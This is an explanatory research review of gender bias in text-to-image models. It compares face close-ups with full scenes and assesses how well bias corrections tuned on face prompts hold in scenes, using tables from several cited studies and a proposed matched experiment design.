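The design of a face test can remove gender differences in face size. Weinmann and colleagues found no such difference for Stable Diffusion XL and suggest that the model interpreted "portrait" more narrowly than the other two, which sometimes showed more of the body. A prompt that demands a close-up would also remove the difference in any model that follows it, because both men's and women's faces would have to fill the frame.

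## Do results from faces predict results in scenes?

A result from faces can carry over to scenes in three ways. The direction carries over if the same gender is in the majority in both, and the size carries over if the female share is about the same. The ranking carries over if the occupations or models with the highest female share in faces also have the highest in scenes. One can hold without the others. If women make up 10% of a model's chefs in close-ups and 30% in kitchen scenes, the direction holds but the size doesn't. The ranking still holds if the female share also rises by 20 points in every other occupation.

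No published study seems to have compared matched close-up and full-scene prompts using the same roles, models and method of labeling gender. The closest evidence comes from an older study that used both a face prompt and an "at work" prompt, and a recent one that placed the same roles in different settings.

### The same 62 occupations in close-up and at work

Seshadri and colleagues wanted to know whether Stable Diffusion exaggerates the bias in its training data. For each occupation, they calculated

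amplification = |female share of generated images − 50| − |female share of training images − 50|.

A positive value means that the generated images are further from an even split than the training images. Stable Diffusion 1.4 averaged 12.57 points across occupations and prompts. But the generated images came from short, neutral prompts, while the training captions were often detailed, and 59.5% of them indicated a gender. People seem to mention gender more when it is unexpected. Captions indicated gender for 68% of the female mechanics in the training data and 30% of the male ones. Many of the female mechanics therefore had captions quite unlike "a photo of a mechanic".

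The amplification fell to 8.66 points when the researchers left out captions that indicated a gender, to 6.76 when they chose captions worded like the prompts, and to 4.35 when they did both. It fell to 0.68 when they used the training captions themselves as prompts. The model was the same throughout, so differences in wording between the prompts and captions accounted for most of the apparent amplification. Wording can distort a comparison of faces and scenes in the same way, because scene prompts usually differ from face prompts in more than framing.

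The study also lists the female share for each occupation and prompt. Some of the percentages for Stable Diffusion 1.4 are:

| Occupation | "Photo of the face of" | "Portrait photo of" | "At work" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Surgeon | 82.5 | 15.6 | 82.5 |
| Photographer | 52.0 | 27.5 | 13.2 |
| Cook | 34.7 | 8.6 | 69.3 |
| Mechanic | 1.6 | 0 | 35.3 |
| Programmer | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

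Calculating the three kinds of transfer from all 62 occupations gives the following comparison with the face prompt:

| Compared with the face prompt | "Portrait photo of" | "At work" |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the average female share (44.7% for faces) | −15.5 points | +1.7 points |
| Average change per occupation, ignoring direction | 16.3 points | 10.5 points |
| Occupations whose majority gender changed | 10 | 8 |
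| Rank correlation, all 62 occupations | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Rank correlation, 26 occupations with 20–80% women in faces | 0.76 | 0.56 |

The average female share is nearly the same for faces and for people at work, but only because large increases in some occupations cancel out large decreases in others. Chance would explain perhaps two or three points of the average change per occupation, since each percentage comes from up to 500 images. Attorneys, cooks, doctors, journalists, physicians and psychologists were mostly male in the face images but mostly female at work, while photographers and students changed from mostly female to mostly male. The other 54 occupations had the same majority in both.

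The high rank correlation of 0.90 depends heavily on occupations such as nurses and programmers, which are near 0% or 100% with every prompt. Among the 26 less extreme occupations, the correlation falls to 0.56. A face test of this model would therefore identify the most one-sided jobs in the "at work" pictures but would predict the order of the rest poorly.

The two close-up prompts also gave different results. Replacing "photo of the face of" with "portrait photo of" changed the shares more than replacing it with "at work" did. A shift between one face prompt and one scene prompt therefore can't be attributed to the type of image. The correlations for the less extreme occupations suggest that adding the workplace changes the order of occupations more than rewording the close-up prompt does, but with 26 occupations, the difference between 0.76 and 0.56 could be chance.

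The results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 are similar. Its average share rose by 0.4 points from faces to work scenes, while the shares for individual occupations changed by 10.7 points on average. The share for cooks again rose by more than 30 points, and the share for photographers fell by more than 30. This is only weak confirmation, since most of the two versions' training was the same.

The "at work" images are also not a fair sample of full scenes. Seshadri and colleagues kept only images with exactly one detected face, which would remove most cooks seen from behind and most busy kitchens. The remaining images are closer to portraits than an unfiltered set would be, so the real difference between faces and scenes could be larger.

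### Ninety-two roles in fitting and unrelated places

Kolli and colleagues designed *ContextBias* to test whether a role keeps its visual associations when the setting changes. They took 92 roles from the American government's list of occupations and wrote three kinds of prompt for each:

- no context, such as "a photo of a chef"
- a fitting context, such as a chef plating a dish in a kitchen
- an unrelated context, such as a chef in a supermarket or a park

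Each role had 18 prompts, including paraphrases and versions with alternative places and activities, for a total of 1,656. SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image each made ten images per prompt, or 66,240 altogether. GPT-5-mini then described every image using the study's list of 30 attributes.

The gender labels hardly changed for the roles the paper highlights. The range in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest percentages among the three kinds of prompt.

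| Role and label | Share with the label, by model | Largest range in any model | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dancer, female | 98–100% | 4.0 points | 79.9 |
| Carpenter, male | 97–100% | 6.7 points | 78.2 |
| Flight attendant, female | 99–100% | 5.0 points | 42.6 |
| Mechanic, male | 94–100% | 8.0 points | 40.0 |
| Nurse, female | 99% | 5.0 points | 32.0 |

The content and style of the scene changed more. Mood, weather and framing became much more uniform in unrelated contexts, while depth of field became more varied. The framing result is the least reliable. When a prompt stated the framing, GPT-5-mini's description matched it only 58% to 68% of the time, depending on the model, compared with at least 99% for gender.

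### Two scores that need care

The first of the study's two scores, Bias Intensity, measures how far one label dominates an attribute, using the same entropy formula as the severity score in *OpenBias*. Kolli and colleagues calculate it both by pooling the images of all 92 roles before scoring and by scoring each role separately and then averaging. The two versions change differently when the context goes from none to unrelated.

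| Attributes | Pooled over roles | Averaged per role |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.457 → 0.499 | 0.757 → 0.721 |
| Scene | 0.430 → 0.524 | 0.642 → 0.657 |
| Camera | 0.668 → 0.665 | 0.805 → 0.743 |
| Objects | 0.251 → 0.309 | 0.694 → 0.654 |
| All | 0.452 → 0.499 | 0.724 → 0.694 |

To see how this can happen, suppose that without context every nurse is a woman and every carpenter is a man. Each role scores 1, but the pooled images are evenly split and score 0. Now suppose that in a supermarket 80% of the nurses are women and the carpenters are still all men. The average score per role falls to 0.64 because the nurses are more mixed, but the pooled score rises to 0.03 because 60% of all the images now show men.

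Kolli and colleagues conclude from their figures that unrelated contexts pull different roles towards a shared default without making each role's stereotype stronger. The pooled increase of 0.047 appears in the abstract, but the per-role figure is more relevant to whether a finding about nurses holds for nurses in another place. Neither figure measures gender alone, since each averages over many attributes.

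The second score, the Context Consistency Score, applies to a single label:

score = percentage of images with the label / (1 + range in percentage points).

The consistency score falls very quickly as the range grows. SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image drew only women for dancers, so each scores 100/(1 + 0) = 100. FLUX.1 drew 98.5% women with a range of 4 points, so it scores 98.5/(1 + 4) = 19.7. The average over the four models is 79.9. By the same formula, the coats that Qwen-Image drew on pharmacists score 50, because they appeared in half of the images with a range of 0. They therefore get a higher consistency score than FLUX.1's dancers, even though nearly all of those dancers were women.

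A single image can account for most of the difference between two scores. The published percentages and test statistics for flight attendants imply 130 images per model, with 20 from one kind of prompt, 50 from another and 60 from the third. The group of 20 is presumably the one without context, which has the fewest prompts. If one of the 130 images doesn't show a woman, the overall share of women is 99.2%. If that image is among the 20, the range is 5 points and the score is 99.2/6 = 16.5. If it is among the 60, the range is 1.67 points and the score is 37.2. Nurses score lower than carpenters in the table above for this reason, not because their gender changes more with the setting.

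### Why stable nurses don't settle the question

The results for dancers and nurses are steady, but they provide little evidence about how results transfer from close-ups, because the prompt "A photo of a chef" doesn't ask for a face. In quick tests for *Beyond the Prompt*, the equally bare prompt "a surgeon" often produced groups of people, so that study switched to "a portrait of a surgeon". The context-free images in *ContextBias* may therefore already be scenes, in which case the experiment compares scenes with an unspecified setting to scenes with a specified one.

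The researchers also removed places and activities that might introduce stereotypes of their own. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of the role, but it also removes one of the main ways a scene could change the gender. Girrbach and colleagues found that places alone can shift the female share from 7% in car-related places to 68% in schools. Results might be much less stable in a test that included such places.

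Roles near 100% also have almost no room to rise. In the figures from Seshadri and colleagues, the 26 less extreme occupations changed by 15 points on average between the face and work prompts, and the other 36 by 7. A fair test needs roles from the middle of the range, but *ContextBias* gives detailed results mainly for roles outside it. Its longer table includes only associations that held steady in at least two of the four models, so it would leave out the roles whose gender changes most.

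Even so, the gender split for some roles in that table did change with context. Scientists were 83% male in SDXL and 82% male in Stable Diffusion 3.5, and in both models that share varied between contexts by more than chance would explain. The table doesn't give the range, and its other figures don't show whether the share rose or fell.

For web developers, the figures are more informative. If the groups again had 20, 50 and 60 images, only one split fits the published statistics for each of the two models that shifted:

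| Men among web developers | No context (20 images) | With context (50 and 60 images) |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | 70% | 98% and 98% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 65% | 88% and 90% |

FLUX.1 generated almost no women as web developers once the prompt named a setting. The percentages for prompts without a setting have a margin of error of about 20 points, but the change was in the same direction in both models. An audit that used only prompts without a setting would have underestimated the skew.

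Kolli and colleagues also report that 93.3% of the associations between roles and labels stayed stable when they reworded prompts or swapped one place or activity for another of the same kind. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the average label appeared in only about 1% of the context-free images, so rarely that a test could hardly detect a change. For camera labels, which appeared in 23.5% of images on average, 65% of the associations stayed stable.

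### Do models keep their order?

An auditor choosing between two image generators cares more about which one is more skewed than about the exact percentages. There is even less evidence on whether results from faces predict that ranking. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, two versions of Stable Diffusion ranked differently depending on the prompt. Version 1.5 had slightly more amplification than version 1.4 with the face prompt (10.87 points compared with 10.24), but less with the work prompt (9.91 compared with 11.68). These gaps are small, so the result shows that similar models can switch order but may not apply to very different ones.

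Comparing images of paramedics across two studies suggests that a larger reversal is possible. *Beyond the Prompt* reports the percentage of men in plain portraits, and *ContextBias* reports one percentage for all three kinds of prompt combined.

| Model | Plain portraits | *ContextBias* prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 82% | 89% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 79% | 97% |
| FLUX.1 | 4% | 93% |
| Qwen-Image | 100% | 99% |

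For paramedics, three of the models produce mostly men in both studies, but FLUX.1 produces almost all women in the first and almost all men in the second. The added settings can't explain this, because even if every exception in the second column came from the context-free prompt, at least half of FLUX.1's context-free paramedics would be men. The cause may be the word "portrait", the description of photographic style that both studies added to their prompts, or the exact variant of FLUX.1. Comparing the two papers isn't enough to separate these explanations. For nurses, both studies found almost only women in all four models, so here too the studies agree most at the extremes.

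Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical*, tested model rankings more systematically. They wrote 1,024 prompts at four levels of detail:

1. an occupation ("A botanist")
2. an occupation with one personal attribute ("An Asian botanist")
3. the same with an activity ("An Asian botanist is listening to music")
4. a long description written by a language model

They then compared four image models that use a large language model to interpret the prompt with four that don't. The first group had the higher average bias score at every level of prompt detail. The scores also rose as the prompts became more detailed, so testing only bare prompts would have understated the skew.

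This is limited evidence about gender in scenes. The score averages gender, age, ethnicity and appearance, leaving out any attribute the prompt states, so gender could follow a different pattern from the combined score. The published ranking by level uses averages across four models, so the order of individual models could still change between levels. Long prompts may also contain hints about gender that the language model added. The third level avoids this problem by adding only an activity.

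The job title can matter as much as the setting. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), a dataset of generated images of people, includes Midjourney images for 67 occupations, each prompted once by job title and once by a description of the role. Men appeared in 82.1% of the images prompted by title and 65.7% of those prompted by description. With one image per prompt, the 16-point gap is only modest evidence, but it is a reason to keep the job title identical when comparing faces and scenes.

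### A matched experiment

The usual contrast between a face and a scene changes two things at once: how much of the person is in the frame, and whether the prompt names a setting. They can be varied separately. One template in *Beyond Content*, for example, asks for a close-up portrait in an outdoor setting. A matched experiment would use all four combinations:

| | No setting named | Setting named |
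|---|---|---|
| Close-up | "A close-up photo of the face of a chef" | "A close-up photo of the face of a chef in a kitchen" |
| Full length | "A full-length photo of a chef" | "A full-length photo of a chef in a kitchen" |

Comparing the rows would show the effect of the framing, and comparing the columns would show the effect of the setting. Each cell needs at least two wordings, since the two close-up prompts in the older study differed by 15 points on average. Some models expand the prompt before drawing, which may turn "a chef" into a chef in a kitchen, so the researcher should switch the expansion off or save the expanded text.

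Many of the roles should come from the middle of the range, chosen from a pilot run with separate images. Sixty roles, with 200 images for each of two wordings in each of the four cells, would require 96,000 images per model, about a seventh of what Girrbach and colleagues generated. The female share for each role in each cell would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, and the difference between two cells would have a margin of about 7.

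The same classifier should label every image after each detected person has been cropped, as Girrbach and colleagues did. But faces are smaller in full-length pictures, and classifiers make different errors on different kinds of image. Shrinking the faces in the close-ups to the size of those in the scenes and labelling them again would reveal some of these errors. Because the pictures are otherwise the same, any change in the share labelled female would be a classification error. People should also label a random sample of images from each cell.

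The results should list unreadable images in their own column. If these images are much more common in the scenes than in the close-ups, they could include enough women that counting them would turn a small measured fall in the female share into a rise. The researcher should analyse pictures with several people separately.

The analysis should then report, for each model:

- **Direction:** the number of roles whose majority gender changes by more than the margin of error.
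- **Size:** the average shift with its sign, and the average shift without it, so that opposite changes can't cancel out unnoticed.
- **Ranking:** the rank correlation between roles, for the whole set and for the middle of the range.

A rank correlation between close-ups and scenes needs a benchmark, because sampling error alone keeps it below 1. The researcher can split the close-ups of each role into two random halves and correlate the results, then correlate the results from the two close-up wordings. If the halves correlate at 0.95, the wordings at 0.80, and close-ups with scenes at 0.78, moving to a scene changes the ranking of roles only slightly more than rephrasing the prompt does. If close-ups and scenes correlated at 0.50, the face test would be a poor substitute for a scene test. Testing whether faces predict the ranking of models would require the same comparison across a dozen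 or more models, since a correlation based on four can easily be high by chance.

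## Does a correction made on face images hold in scenes?

Developers tune and score many bias corrections on face prompts. In published tests on prompts that describe a situation or several people, these corrections usually still reduce bias, but often by much less. Few developers have measured whether the corrections also lead models to show women and men doing the same things.

### Training on faces

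Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, continued the training of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with prompts of the form "a photo of the face of a [occupation], a person". They trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others. The training repeats four steps:

1. The model generates a batch of images from one prompt.
2. A detector crops the largest face in each image, and a classifier estimates the probability that it is male or female.
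3. The program works out which faces would have to change for the batch to match the target split with the least total change.
4. It adjusts the model towards those targets, with penalties for unrealistic faces and for other changes to the picture.

The gender signal comes only from faces. But the correction changes the model's text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, so it can also affect other prompts.

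Their bias score is the absolute difference in counts, averaged over prompts. The table shows the version that balances gender and race together, which they appear to have used for the harder prompts.

| Test prompts | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face of one person | 0.67 | 0.16 | 76% |
| Free-form captions | 0.60 | 0.32 | 47% |
| Faces of two people, largest face counted | 0.46 | 0.26 | 43% |
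| Faces of two people, every face counted | 0.43 | 0.18 | 58% |
| Faces of three people, largest face counted | 0.48 | 0.26 | 46% |
| Faces of three people, every face counted | 0.42 | 0.16 | 62% |

The correction helps in every setting, but it helps most on prompts like those used in training. None of the other rows tests only scenes, because the group prompts still ask for "the faces of" two or three people, and the 40 captions mix scenes, such as a sailor blowing a trumpet in Times Square, with descriptions of just a person, such as "gifted young artist".

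The correction also didn't always work better on portraits than on scenes. The gap fell from 0.84 to 0.03 for "A chef in a white coat leans on a table", but only from 0.76 to 0.59 for "portrait of a flamenco dancer". The weaker average for captions could therefore come from unfamiliar wording, styles or roles as much as from the wider view.

The correction still worked better on faces than on scenes when scenes were added to the training. Shen and colleagues trained another version on a mixture that included 250 sports and 150 captions. The gap fell from 0.67 to 0.23 for faces, but only from 0.56 to 0.37 for people playing a sport and from 0.41 to 0.31 for captions. The mixture contained far more face prompts than scene prompts, which may explain part of the difference.

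The prompt's wording can even reverse a correction's effect. Another method, debiasVL, removes gender-related directions from the prompt's embedding. When Shen and colleagues applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.5 with their own 1,000 occupations, it cut the gap from 0.61 to 0.38 with the template "A photo of a [occupation]" but raised it from 0.67 to 0.98 with the face template.

A good score can be misleading even for faces. Adjusting the part of the model that removes noise, instead of the text encoder, gave almost the same gap (0.22 compared with 0.23). But the lead author and the classifier disagreed about the gender of some of the resulting faces, so the model had partly learned to produce faces that got the right label from the classifier, whether or not they looked that gender to a person.

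### Portraits, captions and groups

*LightFair* (2025) describes another correction to the text encoder. It moves the embedding of each occupation until it is equally far from the average picture of a woman and the average picture of a man in that job. The developers considered backgrounds such as a receptionist's desk a distraction, so they deliberately play down the scene in training by highlighting the person before averaging.

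They trained and tested on portraits, then measured other prompts. In the table, 0 means an even split.

| Test prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Portrait of one person | 0.73 → 0.30 | 0.85 → 0.33 |
| Portrait of two people | 0.35 → 0.13 | 0.65 → 0.54 |
| Portrait of three people | 0.46 → 0.30 | 0.70 → 0.62 |

The correction removes about 60% of the gap in single portraits for both models. In groups, it removes 63% and 35% of the gap for the older model, but only 17% and 11% for the newer one. On 30 free-form captions, it reduces the older model's gap by 21%, from 0.61 to 0.48. A developer who tested only single portraits would conclude that the correction works equally well on both models.

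These measurements cover only gender balance, image quality and the match between picture and prompt. The claim that the corrected pictures keep their original layout rests on sample pictures and an overall similarity score. *LightFair* doesn't compare the postures or objects of women and men. The 2026 method for groups by Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön also has measurements beyond single portraits, but they don't show who does what either.

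### Changing the person but not the room

A correction can also damage the rest of the scene. *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about race. With the prompt "face of successful man with his house", earlier corrections produced more Black and Indian men but also gave them poorer-looking houses.

The paper's own method, Entanglement-Free Attention, picks "female" or "male" at random for each picture and adds that attribute through the cross-attention links between words and regions of the picture. A small network predicts where to add it and how strongly. The network is trained with outlines of the people so that it learns to leave the surroundings unchanged. It also learns to change little when the person already has the chosen gender.

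The researchers tested five corrections on 36 occupations, first with prompts such as "portrait of" an occupation and then with a fitting background added. With two genders, their bias score is the absolute difference between the number of images of each. The last column shows how similar each corrected picture is to the original from the same seed, measured with DINO embeddings, where 1 means identical.

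| Correction | Gap, no background named | Gap, background named | Similarity to original, background named |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.71 | – |
| Concept Algebra | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.834 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.747 |
| Shen and colleagues | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.857 |
| Interpret Diffusion | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.618 |
| Entanglement-Free Attention | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.941 |

This is the clearest evidence that naming a setting in the prompt weakens a correction. The uncorrected model has the same gap with or without a setting, but all four older corrections leave a larger gap when the prompt names one. Entanglement-Free Attention does equally well in both cases. With 160 images per occupation, chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.06, so this test can't distinguish that method's counts from an even split.

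The test has two limits. The researchers used only seeds for which the original model drew a detectable face, which leaves out the hardest scenes. The prompts with backgrounds still include headshots and portraits, so the experiment varies the setting but not the framing.

### The assistant in a pink hat

A single object in a prompt can affect the gender of the person shown as much as a whole background can. *How Bias Binds* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) studies prompts that attach an object to a person, such as "an assistant wearing a pink hat". In CLIP's embeddings, "pink" is close to pictures of women, so adding the hat could make the assistant more likely to be shown as a woman, even after a correction has balanced gender for prompts without the hat.

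Their bias adherence score estimates this influence from the prompt before the model draws anything. For each gender, every selected word gets a weight:

weight = exp((similarity to the main word + similarity to the gender's average picture) / τ),

where τ controls how strongly the largest similarities dominate. The context share is the weight of the context words divided by the weight of all the words, including the main one. The score is the larger of the two genders' distances from 0.5.

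Suppose the weights for "assistant", "pink" and "hat" are 5, 3 and 2 for "female", and 7, 1 and 2 for "male". The context share, which counts "pink" and "hat", is (3 + 2)/10 = 0.5 for "female" and (1 + 2)/10 = 0.3 for "male", so the score is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

The score's name is misleading, because it measures whether the job and its context influence gender equally, not how many women appear. The score can be 0 even if "assistant" and "pink hat" both make the model much more likely to show a woman, as long as their effects are equal. It is more useful as part of the paper's correction, context bias control, which removes the gender component from the context words and adds back a measured amount as the image forms. When the correction doesn't use the score as a starting point, the remaining gap is 0.16 instead of 0.04.

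The table shows the gap for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and four corrections, first without and then with attached objects.

| Correction | CEO | Mechanic | Secretary | Average over roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 → 0.92 | 0.96 → 0.69 | 0.59 → 0.68 | 0.69 → 0.69 |
| SelfDisc | 0.17 → 0.37 | 0.09 → 0.42 | 0.38 → 0.76 | 0.62 → 0.61 |
| DGDebias | 0.04 → 0.61 | 0.86 → 0.93 | 0.52 → 0.78 | 0.68 → 0.73 |
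| FairQueue | 0.03 → 0.04 | 0.05 → 0.11 | 0.01 → 0.04 | 0.03 → 0.04 |
| Context bias control | 0.03 → 0.03 | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.03 | 0.04 → 0.04 |

Some individual failures are severe. DGDebias almost perfectly balances gender among CEOs shown without objects, but not among CEOs who carry or wear something. For mechanics and secretaries, it slightly reduces the gender gap without objects, but with objects it leaves a larger gap than no correction does.

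The averages don't fully support Li and colleagues' conclusion that the attached objects caused SelfDisc and DGDebias to fail. Both methods had already done poorly without the objects, and adding them changed the methods' averages by only −0.01 and +0.05. Results worsened much more for the roles printed in the paper than for the full set.

SelfDisc is the method listed as Interpret Diffusion in the previous table. Two teams tested it on the same base model and the same number of occupations from the same benchmark. After correction, one team found a gap of 0.26 without a background, and the other found 0.62 without an object. The uncorrected gaps were similar, so differences in wording or implementation probably matter more here than the added background or object.

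A balanced gender count can also be misleading when the pictures don't match their prompts. FairQueue's average gap is only 0.03 without objects, but its pictures score 0.33 on an automatic measure of how well they match their prompts, compared with 0.74 for the original model. For nurses, the score falls from 0.67 to 0.12. The gender split is nearly even, but many of the pictures have few recognisable signs of the job.

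These results show that a small addition to a close-up can undo a correction for some roles. They don't cover full scenes, because the main prompts still begin with "a head of a".

### Why a balanced count can leave the layout alone

The previous tests mostly ask who appears. Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how an even gender split can leave the difference in activity unchanged:

| 100 pictures of chefs | Men cooking | Women cooking | Difference |
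|---|---|---|---|
| Before balancing | 48 of 80 (60%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 30 points |
| After balancing | 30 of 50 (60%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 30 points |

Balancing changes how often the model draws each gender. Unless the method also changes what women and men do in the images, the same share of women will be posing as before.

A correction that changes only the person could be an exception. In the example, 54 of the original 100 chefs are cooking. If a method randomly made half of the chefs women and kept every posture, about 54% of each gender would be cooking. Entanglement-Free Attention might therefore reduce the difference, but its developers didn't compare the activities of women and men. It also wouldn't help a user who asks for a woman chef and gets the model's usual picture of one.

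### The first steps fix the layout

To find out when this difference arises, Chakraborty and colleagues ran paired prompts and decoded the model's prediction of the finished picture after each step. The difference in layout reached 80% of its final size after 11% or 12% of the steps in three models, and after 25% in PixArt-Σ.

When the gender word changed partway through image generation, the final picture kept 57% to 81% of the first gender's layout. In three of the four models, the second gender appeared in only 50% to 81% of the pictures, because the early steps had already established the first gender.

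*LightFair* instead assumes that gender emerges late in the process, so it uses the original text encoder for the first quarter and the corrected one afterwards. It reports that gender is almost impossible to see about 30% of the way through, whereas Chakraborty and colleagues could usually recognise it after 11% to 35% of the steps, depending on the model. The LightFair finding comes from filtered versions of the noisy image, while Chakraborty and colleagues used the model's prediction of the final image, which can reveal gender sooner. Whichever account of gender is right, LightFair keeps the original encoder in place while most of the layout forms.

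The correction by Chakraborty and colleagues, Early Attribute Marginalization, acts on those first steps. At each step, the model predicts how to change the noisy image for "a man working as" a chef and for "a woman working as" a chef. The program applies the average of the two predictions and switches to the requested gender after 20 of 50 steps in Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 6 of 28 in FLUX.1.

Averaging favours layouts that are plausible for both genders. In simplified terms, each layout's weight is the square root of the product of its probabilities for men and for women. A layout with a probability of 40% for each gender gets a weight of 0.40, while one with 70% for men and 5% for women gets √(0.70 × 0.05) = 0.19.

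The table compares this method with others on four models, using the role-specific gap from the POSE audit. Each range gives the lowest and highest values across the four models.

| Correction | Role-specific gap left | Pictures showing the requested gender |
|---|---|---|
| Add an instruction to the prompt | 82–86% | 97–100% |
| Follow the neutral prompt first (prompt queuing) | 61–69% | 89–91% |
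| Follow one fixed gender first | 55–63% | 76–82% |
| Fair Diffusion | 71–129% | 95–99% |
| Average both genders first | 28–42% | 95–100% |

Averaging removes 58% to 72% of the gap. The real improvement is probably larger, because chance inflates the measured gap. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, the remaining 38% is within the range expected by chance.

FairQueue, which uses prompt queuing, nearly balanced the counts in *How Bias Binds*, but here prompt queuing leaves about two thirds of the role-specific gap. This is the closest published comparison of one technique on both kinds of bias, though it isn't a direct before-and-after test because the models and set-ups differ.

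Fair Diffusion's 129% on Stable Diffusion 2.0 needs similar caution. For each occupation, Chakraborty and colleagues gave it the two concepts most typical of men and the two most typical of women, and set it to steer each gender away from its own concepts. They didn't use it to balance the numbers of women and men, so the differences it reversed are not evidence that balancing those numbers makes depiction worse.

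Early averaging also has drawbacks. Women performed a task 3 to 10 percentage points more often in every model, but men did so 2 to 6 points less often. The method also changed the perceived skin tone in about half of the pairs. It doesn't affect whether a woman or a man appears when the prompt names no gender, so this layout correction can't replace one that balances the number of women and men. The tests used one prompt template and one person per picture.

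### Which claims can a face-only evaluation support?

A face-only evaluation can show that a correction balances perceived gender in close-ups, for the tested model and wording. The claim can extend to new occupations if the developer left some out of training and tested on them, as Shen and colleagues did. Human reviewers should check whether the pictures still show the job. They should also check a sample of the classifier's gender labels, because a model can learn to produce images that get the intended label without looking that way to people.

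A correction made on face images gives some reason to expect an improvement in scenes, but not one of the same size. The corrections by Shen and colleagues and *LightFair* removed 59% to 76% of the gap on single faces and portraits, but 11% to 63% on captions and groups. For an individual role, even the direction can change, as it did for mechanics and secretaries with DGDebias.

A claim that women and men are shown alike needs evidence from paired full scenes. Testing only close-ups can also make a useful correction look weak. Early averaging reduced the structural effect size, which covers posture, activity and objects, by 79% to 97%, but reduced the presentation effect size, which includes smiles and jewellery, by only 13% to 28%. An evaluation limited to faces would therefore miss most of the improvement.
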